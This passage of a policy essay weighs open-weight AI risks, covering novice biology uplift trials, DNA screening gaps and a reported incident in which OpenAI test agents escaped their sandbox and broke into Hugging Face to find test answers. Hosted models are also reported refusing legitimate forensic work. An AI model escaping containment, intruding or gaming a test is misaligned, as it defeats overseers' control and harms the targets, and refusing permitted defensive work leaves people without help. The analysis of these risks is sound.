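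*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* tested novices on computer-based tasks instead, and found a much larger benefit.

| Study | Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Complete the core laboratory sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Hong and colleagues | Grow cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
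| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% |

Across all the computer-based tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, about three and a half times as high. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

In the laboratory, only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Still, the AI group got further on almost every intermediate step and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

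At the top of the estimated range, the success rate for the core sequence would be 2.35 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about nine more successes per hundred people. That is close to the ten in Righetti's main AI scenario, so the trial makes an effect that large look unlikely for mid-2025 models but doesn't clearly rule it out. The trial also didn't test two important obstacles, getting a laboratory and the materials, because the researchers supplied both.

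### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by doing and find hard to describe. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique better than text.

But some participants failed before their manual skills mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and RAND, reanalysed the AI group's conversations and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with right ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using both the right pieces and the right method, and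 12 of those 29 succeeded.

Of the participants who had a workable plan, 41% completed the task. If all 60 had had one and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed it instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and give better answers to badly written questions. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit, though the reanalysis can't show how many novices would complete the whole sequence.

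In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that people treat very different skills as one barrier. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills. The trial supports part of this argument, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells. But very few completed the core sequence, so novices who can learn each skill may still be unable to combine them.

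Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also warn against relying on the need for tacit knowledge to prevent misuse. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can learn difficult technical work, but it is only one success in chemistry. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money and people, failed with biological agents.

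### Materials and secrecy

An attacker who can do the laboratory work may still need to buy DNA from a company that screens its orders. In a test described by Miller (2026) in *AI Bioweapons*, MIT researchers ordered DNA of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped it. Screening at that level would barely slow an attacker, who could try another company after being refused.

Near-universal screening could be a much stronger barrier. It would stop people with no legitimate reason to order the sequence, even if their AI advice was perfect. It would do less against someone who could get the virus from an existing collection or make DNA with their own machine, and little against a state with its own suppliers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. The analysis concludes that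 cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter state programmes.

Attackers also have to keep their work secret and carry out the attack. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that AI-assisted planning will probably increase the number of terrorist attempts and their success rate. They are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because major physical obstacles remain. Fighters can gain practical skills in war zones that they can't get from open models. In Mexico, for example, drone attacks by cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion for drone training. A group with such experience might get more from an unrestricted model than a novice would.

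The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues also seem to expect later obstacles to stop many people, since a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success would only double their estimate of the risk.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Defenders can respond to hackers, even though hackers don't need to buy DNA or learn laboratory techniques. On July 9, 2026, AI agents began breaking into Hugging Face. They entered through the system that processes datasets, stole credentials and moved through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort alerts, detected the intrusion, and the attack ended on July 13. The company could have caught it sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face's systems had produced alerts, but nobody put them together while the attack was running.

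Responders then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions, and first sent the records to leading models through commercial services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the records contained real attack commands and that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

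The responders switched to a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would normally have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company's systems.

Hugging Face did not yet know who had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with reduced refusals and without its usual filters. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

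The agents' attack on Hugging Face is useful evidence of what leading models can do against a real company without hosted safeguards, although it was not misuse, because nobody had told them to attack. Most of their actions failed, but they could keep trying new approaches until something worked. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents used substantial computing power just to reach the internet, so an attacker with a single rented server might not have got as far.

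The defenders limited the damage. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, and it closed the route they had used to get in. The maker of Artifactory, the software the agents had exploited to escape, fixed the flaw. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that the software's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws. Once customers install the fixes, attackers can't use those flaws against them, whatever model the attackers have.

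### Would vetted access have been enough?

People have used the incident to argue for giving defenders better access to AI. Willison calls it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI’s role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that American restrictions on cybersecurity work could drive customers to Chinese companies.

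Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its conclusion was more modest. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, but said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders looser restrictions. If Hugging Face had been in the programme before the attack, it might have been able to use a hosted model for the analysis.

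The case for open weights is stronger when defenders can't send their data to anyone else. Even then, a developer could license a private copy to a vetted organisation instead of publishing the model, though each extra copy would increase the risk of a leak. Small organisations might also struggle to get vetted, or to afford the hardware for a large model.

### What would settle the dispute

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that open release undermines most proposed defences against misuse, because they assume that bad actors don't have the weights. The essay criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for writing almost 20,000 words about AI risk without mentioning open models. It still describes open models in general as an important public good.

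Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, told the essay's author he expects that by the time an open model becomes dangerous, far stronger closed models will help governments find terrorists and limit the damage from any attack. The essay's author replies that this would require worldwide surveillance within a couple of years, and that biological risk is already emerging while superintelligent models to defend against it are not. That is a good objection for the near term. Kokotajlo's argument also depends on governments using those models well, which a large lead in capability would not guarantee.

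If access decides the risk, attackers should achieve much more with an unrestricted model than with a well-protected hosted one. The laboratory trial can't show whether they do, because it compared unrestricted AI with no AI. A better test would add a third group using hosted models with all their safeguards on. If that group did no better than people with only the internet, while a group using open-weight models with the safeguards removed did much better, the case for restricting release would be far stronger.

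Those who would rather strengthen later barriers need to show that these barriers can stop enough attackers. In the starting case of the earlier formula, the total risk is about 0.62% a year, including the 0.15% that exists without new AI. Removing all comparable open weights would lower it to about 0.24%. To achieve the same reduction, later barriers would have to stop about three in five of the attackers who would otherwise succeed. DNA screening has the advantage of also stopping attackers who don't use AI. But it would first have to perform far better than it did in the MIT test, and the survey that combined screening with closed weights doesn't measure how much screening would achieve alone.

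Those who support open weights because they help defenders have to show that defenders gain more than attackers do, and that vetted access would not give defenders most of the same benefit. One useful measure would compare how quickly users patch flaws with how quickly attackers can exploit them.

The answers are likely to differ between biology and hacking:

| | Making a known virus | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
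| Computing an attacker needs | A few dollars' worth of advice | Little for one target, much more for thousands |
| Main obstacles after access | Laboratory work, materials and secrecy | Detection, patches and the cost of repeated attempts |
| How defenders can use the same weights | Research on vaccines and detection, which takes time to help | Finding flaws and investigating attacks immediately |
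| Most useful later barrier | Screening by every DNA supplier | Faster installation of fixes |

For biology, the case for keeping a model's weights closed is strong once the model can reliably guide novices, because computing is cheap and defences take a long time to build. Before that point, closing the weights may prevent little. Mandatory screening is worth having either way. For hacking, publishing the weights can help both attackers and defenders, so the balance depends on who acts first.

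Hospitals and other targets that are slow to update their software are closer to the biological case, because a published model could remain dangerous to them long after a fix exists.
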